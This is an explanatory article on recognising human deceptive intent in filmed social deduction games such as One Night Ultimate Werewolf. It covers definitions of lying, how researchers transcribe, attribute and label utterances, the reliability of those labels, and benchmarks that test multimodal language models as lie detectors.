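# Recognising deceptive intent in multimodal dialogue from strategic games

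## What deceptive intent is, and why researchers study it in games

Deceptive intent is a speaker's aim to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, whether or not the words are false. Psychologists have studied deception for decades, and computer scientists have more recently tried to detect it automatically, mostly from written text. One line of this work uses social deduction games, in which some players hold secret roles and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. Researchers take videos of people playing such a game, often Werewolf, work out what each player privately knew, and use that to label the dialogue. They then test whether multimodal large language models (MLLMs), language models that also take images, audio or video as input, can tell who is lying and why.

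Games are useful for studying deceptive intent because their rules determine what each player can know. This matters because the same sentence can be honest from one player and a lie from another.

### The rules of Werewolf and One Night Ultimate Werewolf

Werewolf is a version of Mafia, a party game that Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 while studying psychology in Moscow. Each player secretly receives a role. A few are Werewolves, who know one another, and most are Villagers, who know only their own role. At night everyone closes their eyes and the Werewolves silently choose a victim. One player on the village side, the Seer, can secretly check another player's role. By day the survivors argue about who the Werewolves are and vote to eliminate a suspect. Players may lie about their roles as much as they like. Nights and days alternate until the village has eliminated all the Werewolves or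 there are as many Werewolves as remaining villagers.

One Night Ultimate Werewolf shrinks this to one night, a few minutes of discussion and one vote. There are three more cards than players, and the spare cards lie face down in the centre of the table. During the night a narrator calls the roles in a fixed order, and each role carries out its night action, a secret move made before discussion begins. The publisher's script, Bezier Games's *ONUW Online Narration* (2023), gives these actions for the roles that matter most here:

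- The Werewolves open their eyes and look for each other. Some groups let a lone Werewolf look at one centre card.
- The Seer may look at one other player's card or at two centre cards.
- The Robber may swap cards with another player and then looks at the new card.
- The Troublemaker may swap the cards of two other players, without looking at either.
- The Drunk must take a card from the centre in exchange for their own, also without looking.
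- The Insomniac wakes last and checks whether their own card has changed.

Before opening their eyes, all players nudge their own card so that nobody can infer a swap from a card that has moved.

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses films of this game, describes how it ends. Everyone points at a suspect at the same moment, and the player with the most votes dies. The village wins if at least one Werewolf dies; otherwise the Werewolves win. Two further roles complicate the motives. The Minion knows who the Werewolves are and tries to protect them, while the Tanner wins only by getting killed. A player's side depends on the card they hold at the end, so they can change sides during the night without knowing it.

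### Four things that are easily confused

Suppose five people play with eight cards. Anna receives a Werewolf card, Boris is the Seer, David is the Troublemaker, and Clara and Emil are Villagers. The second Werewolf card lies in the centre. At night Anna opens her eyes and finds no partner. Boris looks at Anna's card and sees the Werewolf. David then swaps Anna's card with Clara's. Anna now has a Villager card and Clara has a Werewolf card, but neither of them knows.

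| What it is | Example from the discussion | Do the cards bear it out? | Does the speaker believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Clara says, "I'm a Villager." | No | Yes |
| A lie | Anna says, "I'm a Villager." | Yes, by accident | No |
| A true statement meant to mislead | Anna says that she never looked at another player's card. | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden goal | Boris proposes that everyone name their role, with himself last. He wants Anna to commit herself before he reveals what he saw. | A proposal is neither true nor false | Does not apply |

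Clara and Anna use the same words, but Anna is lying even though her statement is true, while Clara is honestly mistaken. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by telling someone something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The entry shows that a true statement can meet this definition with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery to look for a comrade who he thinks is hiding elsewhere. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner still lied, as did Anna. Some philosophers also require the statement to be false, so for them Anna only tried to lie. Kang and colleagues' labelling rules follow the traditional view and count accidental truths like Anna's as lies.

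Usually, of course, a lie is also false. Had David left the cards alone, Anna's claim would have been both.

Her remark about never looking at another player's card is different. She knows it is true, but she hopes the others will conclude from it that she slept through the night as a Villager does. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. The paper separates it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which a person passively leaves out something relevant. Philosophers who hold the traditional definition would not call an omission a lie, because the person has made no statement. For the same reason, they would not call a question a lie, even if it is meant to mislead.

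Boris has a hidden goal and withholds information for a while, but he deceives nobody because his plan does not depend on anyone believing a falsehood. Anna could make the same proposal so that she hears which roles the others have claimed before she invents her own. Almost everyone in the game has an undeclared goal, so having one is weak evidence of deceptive intent.

Many philosophers also think a person can lie without intending to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a witness who gives untruthful testimony out of fear of a violent defendant and does not care whether anyone believes it. Others hold that lying involves a breach of trust, and that a speaker who thinks the listener has no good reason to expect the truth is not properly asserting anything. If they are right, Anna may not be lying, since everyone at the table knows that the rules permit false statements.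 This dispute changes little for detection, because on any of these accounts Anna wants the other players to believe something she thinks is false.

Research on games does not always keep these categories apart. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority sabotages team missions. Their working definition of deception is intentionally leading a target to form or keep a belief that the deceiver considers false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. This is close to the definition used here, except that "leads" suggests the target must be fooled, while our definition includes lies that nobody believes. Their taxonomy classifies 37 tactics by how the speaker handles information and by the social goal behind the tactic. It sensibly places "truthful misdirection" among the tactics that share clear facts openly. But it puts honest mistakes and sincere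 false beliefs in the same row as hard lying, and describes that row as asserting information known to be false. Clara's claim does not fit that description, because she did not know it was false.

### Why labels are scarce outside games

Training or testing a model to recognise deception requires ground truth, the correct answers against which its output is checked. Those answers depend on what the speaker believed, which researchers can seldom establish outside a game. Camera footage may prove that a witness in a trial described the wrong car, but not that the witness knew the description was wrong. A verdict is even weaker evidence, because it records what a court concluded. In a negotiation, a seller who says she cannot go below a certain price may be the only person who knows her real limit.

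Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, collected 41 public datasets with 387,995 statements and graded the reliability of the labels. Only seven datasets (17 per cent) allow researchers to verify the truth of each statement independently. In 22, the experimenters assigned the labels, typically by telling some participants to be truthful and others to lie, and nobody can check the individual statements. The labels in eight more rest on strong outside indicators, and those in three rest on weaker proxies or someone's judgement. The last dataset mixes several levels of reliability.

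An assigned label can be quite reliable for a whole account but a poor guide to any given sentence in it. For example, a participant who has to invent a holiday may borrow the hotel, the weather and the food from a real one. Fabrication is the main type of deception in 30 of the 41 datasets, while lies embedded in otherwise truthful accounts are the main type in only one.

These proportions describe only the datasets that Borgese and colleagues could obtain. They identified 134 and retrieved 49, of which 41 were usable. When they wrote to 82 authors about the missing ones, 11 replied and three supplied data. Most of the usable datasets (31 of 41) are typed text, which researchers cannot use to study voices and faces.

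### What a game supplies and what it leaves out

In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, researchers can reconstruct each player's knowledge state, meaning what the player privately knows when speaking. To do this, they need to know which card each player received, who looked at which card and who swapped what. They can then tell that Clara spoke honestly and Anna did not, even though the cards on the table suggest the reverse. Kang and colleagues point out that the roles at the start and end are not enough, so they annotated the night actions by hand. If Boris had looked at Emil's card instead of Anna's, every card would have ended up in the same place, but an accusation against Anna would have been a guess.

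The game also gives people a reason to lie. Anna is likely to lose if she tells the truth at the start, and she decides for herself when to lie, to whom and how much. This is closer to ordinary deception than an experiment in which a researcher tells people to lie. Her opponents question her, and she has to keep her story consistent with what she said earlier and with whatever the others reveal. A single short game can produce outright lies, half-truths, honest mistakes and accusations about the same few facts.

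Even a complete record of the night shows what a player saw, not whether she remembered it or understood the rules. Researchers have to assume that she did, so a Drunk who forgets that she has swapped her card will look like a liar in the data. The record also doesn't show why a player said something. It establishes that Anna knew she had received a Werewolf card, but researchers have to interpret whether a given question of hers was a trap, a diversion or idle curiosity.

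Games also lack much of the social context of deception elsewhere. Everyone has agreed to play and expects lies, and a player caught lying loses only a round of a party game. Kang and colleagues describe the deception in Werewolf as high-stakes, which seems too strong for recreational matches. Nobody's job, liberty or marriage depends on the outcome, and players are dealt the liar's role at random. Kang and colleagues caution that their labels are objective only under the rules of the game and that transfer to deception elsewhere has yet to be validated.

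### Why one sentence or one clip is often not enough

Multimodal data combine text with sound, images or video. For recorded games, this usually means a transcript aligned in time with the audio and video, so that researchers can examine the words of an utterance (one stretch of speech by one speaker) alongside the speaker's tone of voice, face and gestures. Researchers hope to find signs of deception in one channel that are hidden in another. *MISID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of filmed deception games, includes labels for inconsistencies between channels, such as a fleeting expression that contradicts a verbal agreement.

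A multi-turn dataset preserves each conversation as a sequence of many utterances that respond to one another. Lin and colleagues compare their dataset, *MISID*, with 25 others on dialogue and intent. In 17 of those, dialogues have at most ten turns, while the games in *MISID* have between 154 and 555. Long strategic dialogues were already available, notably from the board game Diplomacy, but that dataset contains only text.

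Anna's game shows why the sequence matters. Suppose that halfway through the discussion David announces that he swapped Anna's card with Clara's. If Anna believes him, she now thinks she holds a Villager card. Her claim "I'm a Villager" was a lie when she made it two minutes ago, but it would be honest if she repeated it now. Her interests have also changed, because she now wins if Clara dies, and her best move may be to confess that she began the night as a Werewolf. Clara, who has been honest so far, now has a motive to cast doubt on David's story. The announcement changes all this even though no card has moved since the night. Someone who saw only a clip of Anna's claim could not tell whether she made it before or after the announcement. Her face would be a poor guide, because people who judge by intuition typically detect lies only slightly more often than chance, as Borgese and colleagues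 note.

Kang and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to judge statements from One Night Ultimate Werewolf with and without the preceding dialogue. On statements whose correct label was true or false, it was right 39.4 per cent of the time with the dialogue and 13.4 per cent without it. When the task was to recognise the purpose of an utterance, such as accusing someone or asking a question, the average score rose slightly without the dialogue. These results come from one fairly old model and one set of games, but the contrast is plausible, because an accusation is usually recognisable from its wording, whereas its honesty depends on what the accuser had seen and heard by then.

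## How games are recorded and turned into datasets

To label Anna's "I'm a Villager" as a lie from a film of her five-player game, annotators have to transcribe the words, identify her as the speaker, find where she says them in the video, and work out which cards she had seen. A mistake at any of these steps can make the label wrong. For example, if a transcript swaps the speakers of Anna's lie and Clara's honest statement, Anna looks honest and Clara appears to be lying, even though every word is correct.

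### From speech to text

Most projects start with automatic transcription and have people correct it. For *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first marked the start of each game, when the narrator begins speaking, and the end, just before the vote. They uploaded the clips and the players' names and roles to Rev, a commercial transcription service, which returned each utterance with a speaker's name and a timestamp. Annotators then watched the clips and corrected the words, names and timing.

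Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, measured how much correcting an automatic transcript with a word list reduces its errors. Their dataset, WereBench, consists of Werewolf games from *Panda Kill*, a Chinese television programme. Two annotators cut out advertisements and sponsors' cards, and an automatic tool then transcribed the speech. The team compared four hours of the output with a transcript that two people had checked in full. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, fell from 8.1 to 4.9 per cent after the correction.

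That still leaves about one error for every twenty words. Most are probably harmless, but players in televised Werewolf refer to one another by seat number, and the Mandarin words for four (*sì*) and ten (*shí*) sound similar. Confusing them turns an accusation against player 4 into one against player 10. The overall error rate doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Attaching voices and faces to players

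Diarisation means working out who speaks when. For *MISID*, Lin and colleagues converted every soundtrack to a single channel with 16,000 samples per second and ran Pyannote 3.1, a diarisation program. Such programs find the stretches that contain speech, turn each into a list of numbers that represents the voice, and group similar voices. The resulting speakers are anonymous, so someone still has to establish that "speaker 3" is Anna. Short interjections and overlapping speech make the grouping harder, and both are common in Werewolf. Lin and colleagues filtered the output, merged fragments and corrected the rest by hand, but they give no error rate.

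They treated faces in a similar way. A detector finds the faces in the video, and software converts each one into a set of numbers, which should be close together for two pictures of the same person. A method called DBSCAN then looks for dense groups. It starts from a face that has enough neighbours within a set distance, adds those neighbours, then adds theirs, until there are no more close matches. DBSCAN is suitable because it doesn't need the number of people in advance, and it leaves isolated points, such as a face half hidden by a hand, outside every group. However, it can merge two people who look alike if the set distance is too large, or split one person into two groups when the lighting changes if the distance is too small.

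Song and colleagues had an easier task because the programme shows name plates and a fixed seating order. Their annotators used these to assign each utterance to a player. To check the results, two annotators independently repeated the work on 10 per cent of the material, and the team calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for speakers was 0.97. With twelve equally talkative players, two annotators guessing at random would agree one time in twelve, so a kappa of 0.97 means they agreed on about 97 per cent of utterances.

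For the game logs, which record votes and events, kappa was 0.93. The allowance for chance can matter much more here. If a log records whether each player used a special power, and nine in ten entries are "no", two annotators who filled it in at random at those rates would agree 82 per cent of the time but have a kappa of zero. To reach 0.93, they would have to agree on nearly 99 per cent of the entries. Both of WereBench's scores are very high, but kappa measures only consistency, so two annotators who copied the same wrong name plate would still count as agreeing.

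### Matching words to pictures

A model that combines words with faces needs each utterance matched to the right few seconds of video. Lai and colleagues assumed that each utterance lasted from its timestamp until the next utterance began, about two seconds on average. They extended shorter clips to two seconds to tolerate small timing errors. This is a reasonable approximation, but a pause makes the clip too long, and an interruption can make it too short. They took 32 evenly spaced frames from each clip and cut every frame into left, centre and right squares to cover the whole table. The model therefore received everyone's face and gestures, but no indication of who was speaking.

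Kang and colleagues isolated the speaker instead. For MIDA, their benchmark of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, they marked the speaker's position in the picture, cropped the face and body, and used separate software to measure features of the voice. Cropping removes most of the clutter, but it also removes the other players' reactions, such as Clara flinching when Anna accuses her.

Televised games add a further complication because an editor chooses the shots. Song and colleagues value the moving cameras and cuts in *Panda Kill* because they capture fleeting expressions. But when the programme cuts to a nervous listener, the face on screen is not the speaker's, and an editor who knows the roles may prefer to show a Werewolf at a tense moment. A model could then learn patterns in the editing while appearing to recognise deception.

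### Reconstructing the game

Lai and colleagues had annotators record each player's starting role, final role and vote. This is often enough to work out who swapped cards. In one of their four-player games, the Werewolf and the Seer finish with each other's cards, as do the Troublemaker and the Robber. The Troublemaker must have swapped the Werewolf's and Seer's cards, and the Robber must have swapped cards with the Troublemaker.

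In the same game, one player claims to be the Seer and to have forgotten what was on the card. The starting roles show whether that player was the Seer, but not which card the Seer looked at. Researchers need the night actions to learn that, and Kang and colleagues later added these for games from the same collection.

Classic Werewolf lasts longer and needs a longer log. For each game in WereBench, experts wrote down the sequence of days and nights, every daily vote, the deaths announced each morning, and the use of special powers and their effects. They also recorded the official rules, because the programme uses 15 rule variants and 30 roles. In one game, a "Mechanical Wolf" can kill two players a night once all the other Werewolves have gone. An annotator who did not know this rule would misjudge what that player had to gain when a teammate was eliminated.

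### What the collections contain

Researchers studied filmed Werewolf games well before large language models existed. The Idiap Wolf corpus dates from 2010, when Gokul Chittaranjan and Hayley Hung tried to predict deceptive roles and game outcomes from how players spoke and interrupted one another. Box of Lies, from 2019, has transcripts, sound and video, but only two players, one of whom describes something while the other guesses whether the description is true. The Diplomacy dialogues are text only. The table compares four newer collections, all with transcripts, sound and video.

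| Dataset | Game | Players | Size | What the labels cover | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf Among Us, Lai and colleagues | One Night Ultimate Werewolf, with eight games of Avalon | Groups of 4 to 6 | 199 games, 22.1 hours, 26,647 utterances | Persuasion strategies, roles, votes | Online, after the user accepts an agreement; YouTube games as links |
| MIDA, Kang and colleagues | One Night Ultimate Werewolf | Groups from the same films | 2,360 utterances | Truth or falsity given what the speaker knew; persuasion strategies; night actions | Release promised |
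| WereBench, Song and colleagues | Televised Werewolf | 48 people | More than 80 games and 100 hours | Roles, votes, special powers, decisive moments | Programme on YouTube and Bilibili |
| MISID, Lin and colleagues | Deception games with elimination votes | 15 people, about 12 per game | 9.15 hours, 3,962 utterances | Lies, emotions, key facts, mismatches between channels | Download page |

MIDA reuses games from Werewolf Among Us, so the two datasets should not count as independent evidence. MIDA takes 819 utterances from Ego4D, a large collection of video from cameras worn by volunteers, and 1,541 from YouTube. Lai and colleagues had already transcribed both sets of games for Werewolf Among Us. A model trained on all of Werewolf Among Us and then tested on MIDA would be tested partly on conversations from its training data.

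The number of utterances is also a poor way to compare the sizes of datasets, because utterances differ in length. An utterance lasts about two seconds in Werewolf Among Us, while the total running time of *MISID* divided by its number of utterances is about eight seconds. In WereBench the natural unit is a speech, which averages 390 tokens (words or pieces of words) and probably lasts a couple of minutes. A speech that long can contain both true and false claims, so a single label for it would mean much less than a label for one short sentence.

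WereBench's token count looks wrong. Song and colleagues report 32.4 million tokens of speech in a little over 100 hours of video, which would be about 90 tokens a second, many times faster than anyone talks. At 390 tokens per speech, it would also require some 83,000 speeches, or more than 1,000 in every game.

The other statistics fit together quite well. If twelve players each make one 390-token speech in each of the dataset's 240 day-night cycles, the total is about 1.1 million tokens. Over 100 hours, that is some 190 tokens a minute, which is an ordinary speaking rate. The published total is nearly thirty times larger. It may include text that the team repeated in many test questions, or it may be a mistake. The hours and the number of games are safer measures of WereBench's size.

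### The same people in game after game

*MISID* contains 120 role instances, each of which is one person playing one role in one game. With an average of 12 players per game, that makes about ten games, and the average of 374.7 turns per game also suggests ten or eleven. Only 15 different people take part, so each appears in about eight games, and any two twelve-player games share at least nine people.

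Players who appear in several games are a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a model on the data. Suppose one regular player drew a Werewolf card in six of her eight games. A model could learn to label her a liar from her face or voice alone, without learning anything about lying. If researchers trained it on seven of those games and tested it on the eighth, it might well score highly because she was also in the training data.

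The model might also learn a real sign of deception that is specific to one person, such as speaking faster when she lies. This would help it detect her lies in every game she plays, but could lead it to misclassify a stranger who always speaks fast as deceptive.

Researchers can guard against both problems by splitting the data by player rather than by game. With 15 players, they would train on the utterances of 14, test on those of the fifteenth, and repeat this for each player in turn. They should also remove the test player's face from the background of the training clips. Even then, 15 people are too few to estimate precisely how well the model would do with strangers, no matter how many utterances they produce.

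Lin and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their own evaluation by testing existing models without training them on *MISID*, but they also offer the dataset as a standard benchmark for training. The other collections have a milder version of the problem. WereBench has 48 players in more than 80 games, and most videos in Werewolf Among Us contain several games, presumably with the same group. All the games from one video should therefore go into either the training data or the test data.

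### Novices, hobbyists and television players

The Ego4D players are mostly beginners, while those on YouTube tend to know the game well. Lai and colleagues found the YouTube videos by searching for the game's name and choosing those with four or five players and the basic set of roles. Kang and colleagues report that about 52.5 per cent of utterances in the Ego4D games served no strategic purpose, compared with 38.4 per cent on YouTube. They also report that players' declarations of their own role were false 18.9 per cent of the time in Ego4D and 51.6 per cent on YouTube, while claims offered as evidence were false 11.5 per cent of the time in Ego4D and 36.8 per cent on YouTube.

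Experience is a plausible explanation, since beginners may struggle just to remember the rules. But people who publish their games may also lie more boldly to entertain their audience. Kang and colleagues labelled only some of the YouTube utterances, so part of the difference may come from which ones they selected.

Song and colleagues chose the television games in WereBench for their entertainment value and variety of language, and annotators highlighted decisive moments involving the most valuable player. They contrast these games with an earlier collection from online Werewolf platforms, where people sit idle, lose their connection or make moves at random. Their choice gives cleaner examples of skilled play but leaves out the clumsy lies and half-hearted denials that are probably more typical of deception by ordinary people.

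Recordings from different sources also look different. Lai and colleagues trained models to recognise persuasion strategies in the YouTube games and then tested them on Ego4D. RoBERTa, a text model, reached an average F1 score of 61.5 out of 100, against 57.5 when trained on the smaller Ego4D set. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding video to the YouTube-trained model lowered its score by 3.0 points. The same change lowered a second model's score by 0.8 points and raised a third's by 1.1. Lai and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in camera position, viewing angle and lighting. People seem to argue in much the same way in both sets of games, but a model trained on video from one source may do worse on video from another.

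### What the players agreed to

The Ego4D participants gave informed consent to the recording, and the project removed personally identifying information. An ethics board also approved Lai and colleagues' study. The justification for using the YouTube players' recordings is weaker. Kang and colleagues describe these games as publicly available and say that they add no personal information beyond what is already public. That claim is hard to reconcile with MIDA's purpose, because labelling a recognisable person as lying at a given moment adds new information about that person. Few players would be embarrassed by a lie told in a game, but they might object more strongly to someone using their face and voice to build a lie detector.

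Publication also shows only that the uploader wanted the video online, not that everyone at the table agreed to that, let alone to this kind of research. The players on *Panda Kill* presumably agreed to appear on television, but Song and colleagues do not mention the players' consent in their ethics statement. They claim there that the work involves no personally identifiable information, although the videos show faces and the annotators identified speakers by their name plates. Lin and colleagues say only that their material comes from public online videos.

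As precautions, Lai and colleagues ask users to promise not to use the dataset for malicious purposes such as impersonation, manipulation or harassment, and they distribute the YouTube games as links instead of copies. If an uploader deletes a video, later users can no longer get it from the link. This gives the people on film some chance to withdraw, if they can persuade the uploader. However, the dataset may shrink over the years, and later teams may be unable to repeat an experiment on exactly the same games.

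## How a statement is labelled true, false or neutral

For MIDA, Kang and colleagues compare each utterance with the speaker's knowledge state at the moment of speaking and give it one of three veracity labels. If K is that knowledge state and s is the statement, the rule is:

- TRUE if K entails s
- FALSE if K entails not-s
- NEUTRAL otherwise

K entails s if s must hold whenever everything in K holds. To apply the rule, an annotator goes through four steps:

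1. Reconstruct the night, action by action, to find out where each card went and who saw it.
2. Work out what the speaker knows at this point in the discussion.
3. Decide whether the utterance makes a factual claim that this knowledge could settle. Questions, commands, jokes, opinions, promises and "if" sentences don't, so they are NEUTRAL.
4. Compare the remaining claims with what the speaker knows.

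### The rule applied to one game

Anna was the only Werewolf in her five-player game. Boris saw her card before David secretly swapped it with Clara's Villager card. The table shows how five things the players might say are labelled under the rulebook.

| Statement | What the speaker knows | What the cards show | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris: "I looked at Anna's card and she's a Werewolf." | He saw the Werewolf card but not the swap | Clara has that card now | TRUE | Outdated information |
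| Anna: "I'm a Villager." | She received a Werewolf card | She holds a Villager card now | FALSE | Failed lie |
| Emil: "Clara's a Werewolf." | Only his own card | He is right | NEUTRAL | Lucky guess |
| Boris: "There's only one Werewolf among us." | He has seen one other player's card | He is right | NEUTRAL | Overgeneralisation |
| Anna: "I think Emil's the Werewolf." | Nobody else woke as a Werewolf | Emil is a Villager | NEUTRAL | Strategic opinion |

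The first row shows that "entails" must be read loosely. Boris knows that the game includes a Troublemaker, so he can't be certain that Anna still has the card he saw. Clara can't be certain that she is still a Villager either. On a strict reading, most honest declarations of identity would be NEUTRAL. The rulebook avoids this by treating what a player last saw as true until the player learns otherwise, which is also how people talk during the game.

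Kang and colleagues illustrate a failed lie with a Werewolf who claims to be the Robber while another player holds the Robber card. This example is odd because the claim is still false. Anna's claim is a better test, since the swap has made it true.

The example of overgeneralisation is more troublesome. A lone Werewolf looks at one centre card, sees a Villager and announces that the centre cards are all safe. The rulebook labels this NEUTRAL because she has seen only one of the three cards. But in a game with two Werewolf cards, like Anna's, she can work out that the other Werewolf card is in the centre, since no partner woke up with her. The rulebook labels correct deductions from certain information TRUE, so it should presumably label a claim that contradicts such a deduction FALSE. NEUTRAL would be right if the game had only one Werewolf card.

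The rule also doesn't specify how much a player learns from what the others say. Once David has announced the swap, Anna's claim to be a Villager is a lie only if she thinks he is bluffing. The record of the night shows what she saw but not whether she believes David, so it can't be used to determine whether she is lying.

### Does the final card decide?

In an appendix, Kang and colleagues write that a player's final role, after the night actions, determines whether the player's statements are truthful. This contradicts their main rule. Under the appendix's rule, Anna's lie would be labelled TRUE and Clara's honest "I'm a Villager" would be labelled FALSE.

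The sentence is probably a mistake. It summarises the instructions for the tested models, which link the final card to winning but define TRUE and FALSE by what the speaker knows. The labelling instructions use the same definitions, and their rules on outdated information and failed lies would make no sense if the final card determined the label. Anyone who reuses the dataset should still check a few statements by players whose cards moved without their knowledge, since only those would show which rule was used.

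A harder case is a Robber who takes a Werewolf card, looks at it and says, "I'm the Robber." The statement is true of the card he was dealt but false of the one he knows he now holds, and the rulebook's examples don't settle how to label it. He is probably hiding his new card if he stops there, but if he goes on to explain whom he robbed and what he found, he is just recounting events in order.

### Who applies the rule

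After recording the night actions, Kang and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, the rulebook, the full transcript of each game and a file with the players' starting and final roles, night actions and votes. They instructed it to reconstruct the night, label every line and briefly explain each label. Labelling all 2,360 utterances took about six hours and cost roughly $50, or two cents per utterance.

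This division of labour is sensible because a language model can't recover the night actions from the transcript. There are only a few of these actions per game, but comparing thousands of lines with them is tedious for people.

However, the files that Gemini labelled contained no sound or pictures. If Emil, a Villager, rolls his eyes and says, "Oh sure, I'm the Werewolf," everyone at the table can tell he is joking, and the rulebook counts jokes as NEUTRAL. The transcript shows only a Villager making a claim he knows is false, so Gemini might label it FALSE. A model that correctly recognises the sarcasm from the video could then be marked wrong.

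### How many statements are lies

In the Ego4D part of MIDA, 84.5 per cent of the 819 utterances are NEUTRAL, which leaves about 127 that are TRUE or FALSE. Kang and colleagues published a breakdown by the purpose of the utterance in MIVA, an earlier version of the benchmark:

| Purpose (Ego4D games) | Utterances | TRUE | FALSE | NEUTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring an identity | 53 | 77.4% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
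| Offering evidence | 96 | 57.3% | 11.5% | 31.3% |
| Defending oneself | 98 | 28.6% | 11.2% | 60.2% |
| Accusing | 89 | 7.9% | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Calling for action | 52 | 9.6% | 1.9% | 88.5% |
| Asking questions | 124 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 94.4% |
| No strategy | 430 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 96.5% |

By these percentages, at most 41 utterances are lies, or 5 per cent of the total. The real number is probably lower, because one utterance can serve several purposes and appear in several rows. Accusations are mostly NEUTRAL because few players have seen the card of the person they accuse.

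Experienced YouTube players lied more often than the Ego4D novices, but the novices' percentages come from just 10 false declarations of identity and 11 false evidence claims.

The share of false statements in the YouTube data also changed between versions. In MIVA, which included only 543 YouTube utterances, 12 of 42 declarations (28.6 per cent) and 18 of 60 evidence claims (30.0 per cent) were false. When Kang and colleagues extended the sample to 1,541 utterances for MIDA, the share rose to 51.6 per cent for declarations and 36.8 per cent for evidence claims. Unless they also changed some of the old labels, the new material must have come from games with much more lying about roles. The experienced players lied more often in both versions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which utterances the team selected.

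### How well people checked the labels

Kang and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with human judgements on 5 per cent of the MIVA data and found 87.8 per cent agreement. For MIDA, they used 20 per cent of the Ego4D part and reported 96.6 per cent agreement.

Both figures make the agreement look better than it is, because most utterances are NEUTRAL. Labelling every line in the Ego4D part NEUTRAL would match 84.5 per cent of the labels without identifying any lies. If the people and Gemini both used the three labels in about the proportions found in the Ego4D part, they would agree on roughly 73 per cent of lines by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, would then be about 0.55 for MIVA, which is mediocre, and about 0.87 for MIDA, which is good.

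The MIDA check wasn't independent, because the annotators "checked and revised" existing labels. The 96.6 per cent is the share they left unchanged. A person who sees the label NEUTRAL needs a reason to change it, so doubtful cases tend to stay as they are. Psychologists call this influence of a suggested answer anchoring. When two people label the same lines separately, neither sees a suggested answer, and their disagreements show where the rules are unclear.

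Research on other labelling tasks suggests that this concern is real but not always serious. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes a 1993 experiment in which people marked words as nouns, verbs and so on. Those who edited a program's output agreed with one another more than those who started from scratch, perhaps partly because they accepted the same suggestions.

People can also be willing to overrule a model. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's errors, including 99 unrelated tweets that it had labelled as comments on the subject. Those errors were often easy to see, but a wrong label in Werewolf can be much harder to spot because the annotator has to remember who had seen which card.

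The final labels also depend on who checks them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people with more negative attitudes towards AI changed more of its labels. They changed more correct labels too, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. More than half of the participants skipped the attitude survey, so the finding about attitudes may not hold for all of them.

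The annotators of MIDA changed only about one label in thirty, yet the macro-F1 of one tested model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 56.1 to 51.0 on the same utterances. Macro-F1 averages a model's scores on the three labels, so the rare FALSE label counts as much as the common NEUTRAL one. Kang and colleagues conclude from the high agreement that the dataset contains very little label noise. That is fair for the labels as a whole, but it is little evidence that the lies are labelled correctly. A better test would have two people label a sample rich in identity and evidence claims without seeing Gemini's answers.

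Gemini-2.5-Pro is also one of the 12 models that Kang and colleagues test, so it is scored against labels that it largely produced itself. During testing it is no longer given the roles and night actions, so its answers can differ from those labels. It could still benefit if it classifies borderline sentences the same way both times, for example as claims or opinions. Any such advantage was too small to put it first, as GPT-4o had a higher macro-F1 on both parts of the dataset. The ranking would still be cleaner without the labelling model.

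### Deception that the labels miss

The rulebook labels opinions NEUTRAL because they are not factual claims, "regardless of any perceived deceptive intent". A Werewolf who says "I don't think he's a Werewolf" to protect his partner has therefore made a NEUTRAL statement, and the rulebook includes an almost identical example.

Under the formula, the statement should instead be labelled FALSE. The speaker knows that his partner is a Werewolf, so he also knows that he thinks his partner is one. His statement about his own opinion contradicts that knowledge.

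Kang and colleagues exclude opinions to keep the labels objective. This is right for most opinions, since nobody can check whether Emil really finds Clara suspicious. But the game record proves that the two Werewolves saw each other during the night, so the rulebook excludes a lie that is unusually easy to verify. A trivial change of wording would also change the label, since "He's not a Werewolf" would be FALSE.

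Promises and questions are NEUTRAL as well. If Anna tells Emil, "I'll vote for Boris," while planning to vote for Emil, she is deceiving him, but under the rulebook her statement is NEUTRAL because she might change her mind. If she truthfully says that she never looked at another player's card, hoping to pass for a Villager, the label is TRUE.

The labels therefore record whether a player told a direct lie about the facts of the game, which is narrower than deceptive intent. A model that flags the Werewolf's "I don't think he's a Werewolf" as deceptive gets no credit, even though that is a correct reading of the game.

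### Asking the players themselves

Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, asked players of the board game Diplomacy to label their own lies. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need to form alliances and to break them at the right moment. Players marked each message they sent as truthful or a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The dataset contains 17,289 messages from 12 games, most of them labelled for both the sender's intent and the recipient's suspicion.

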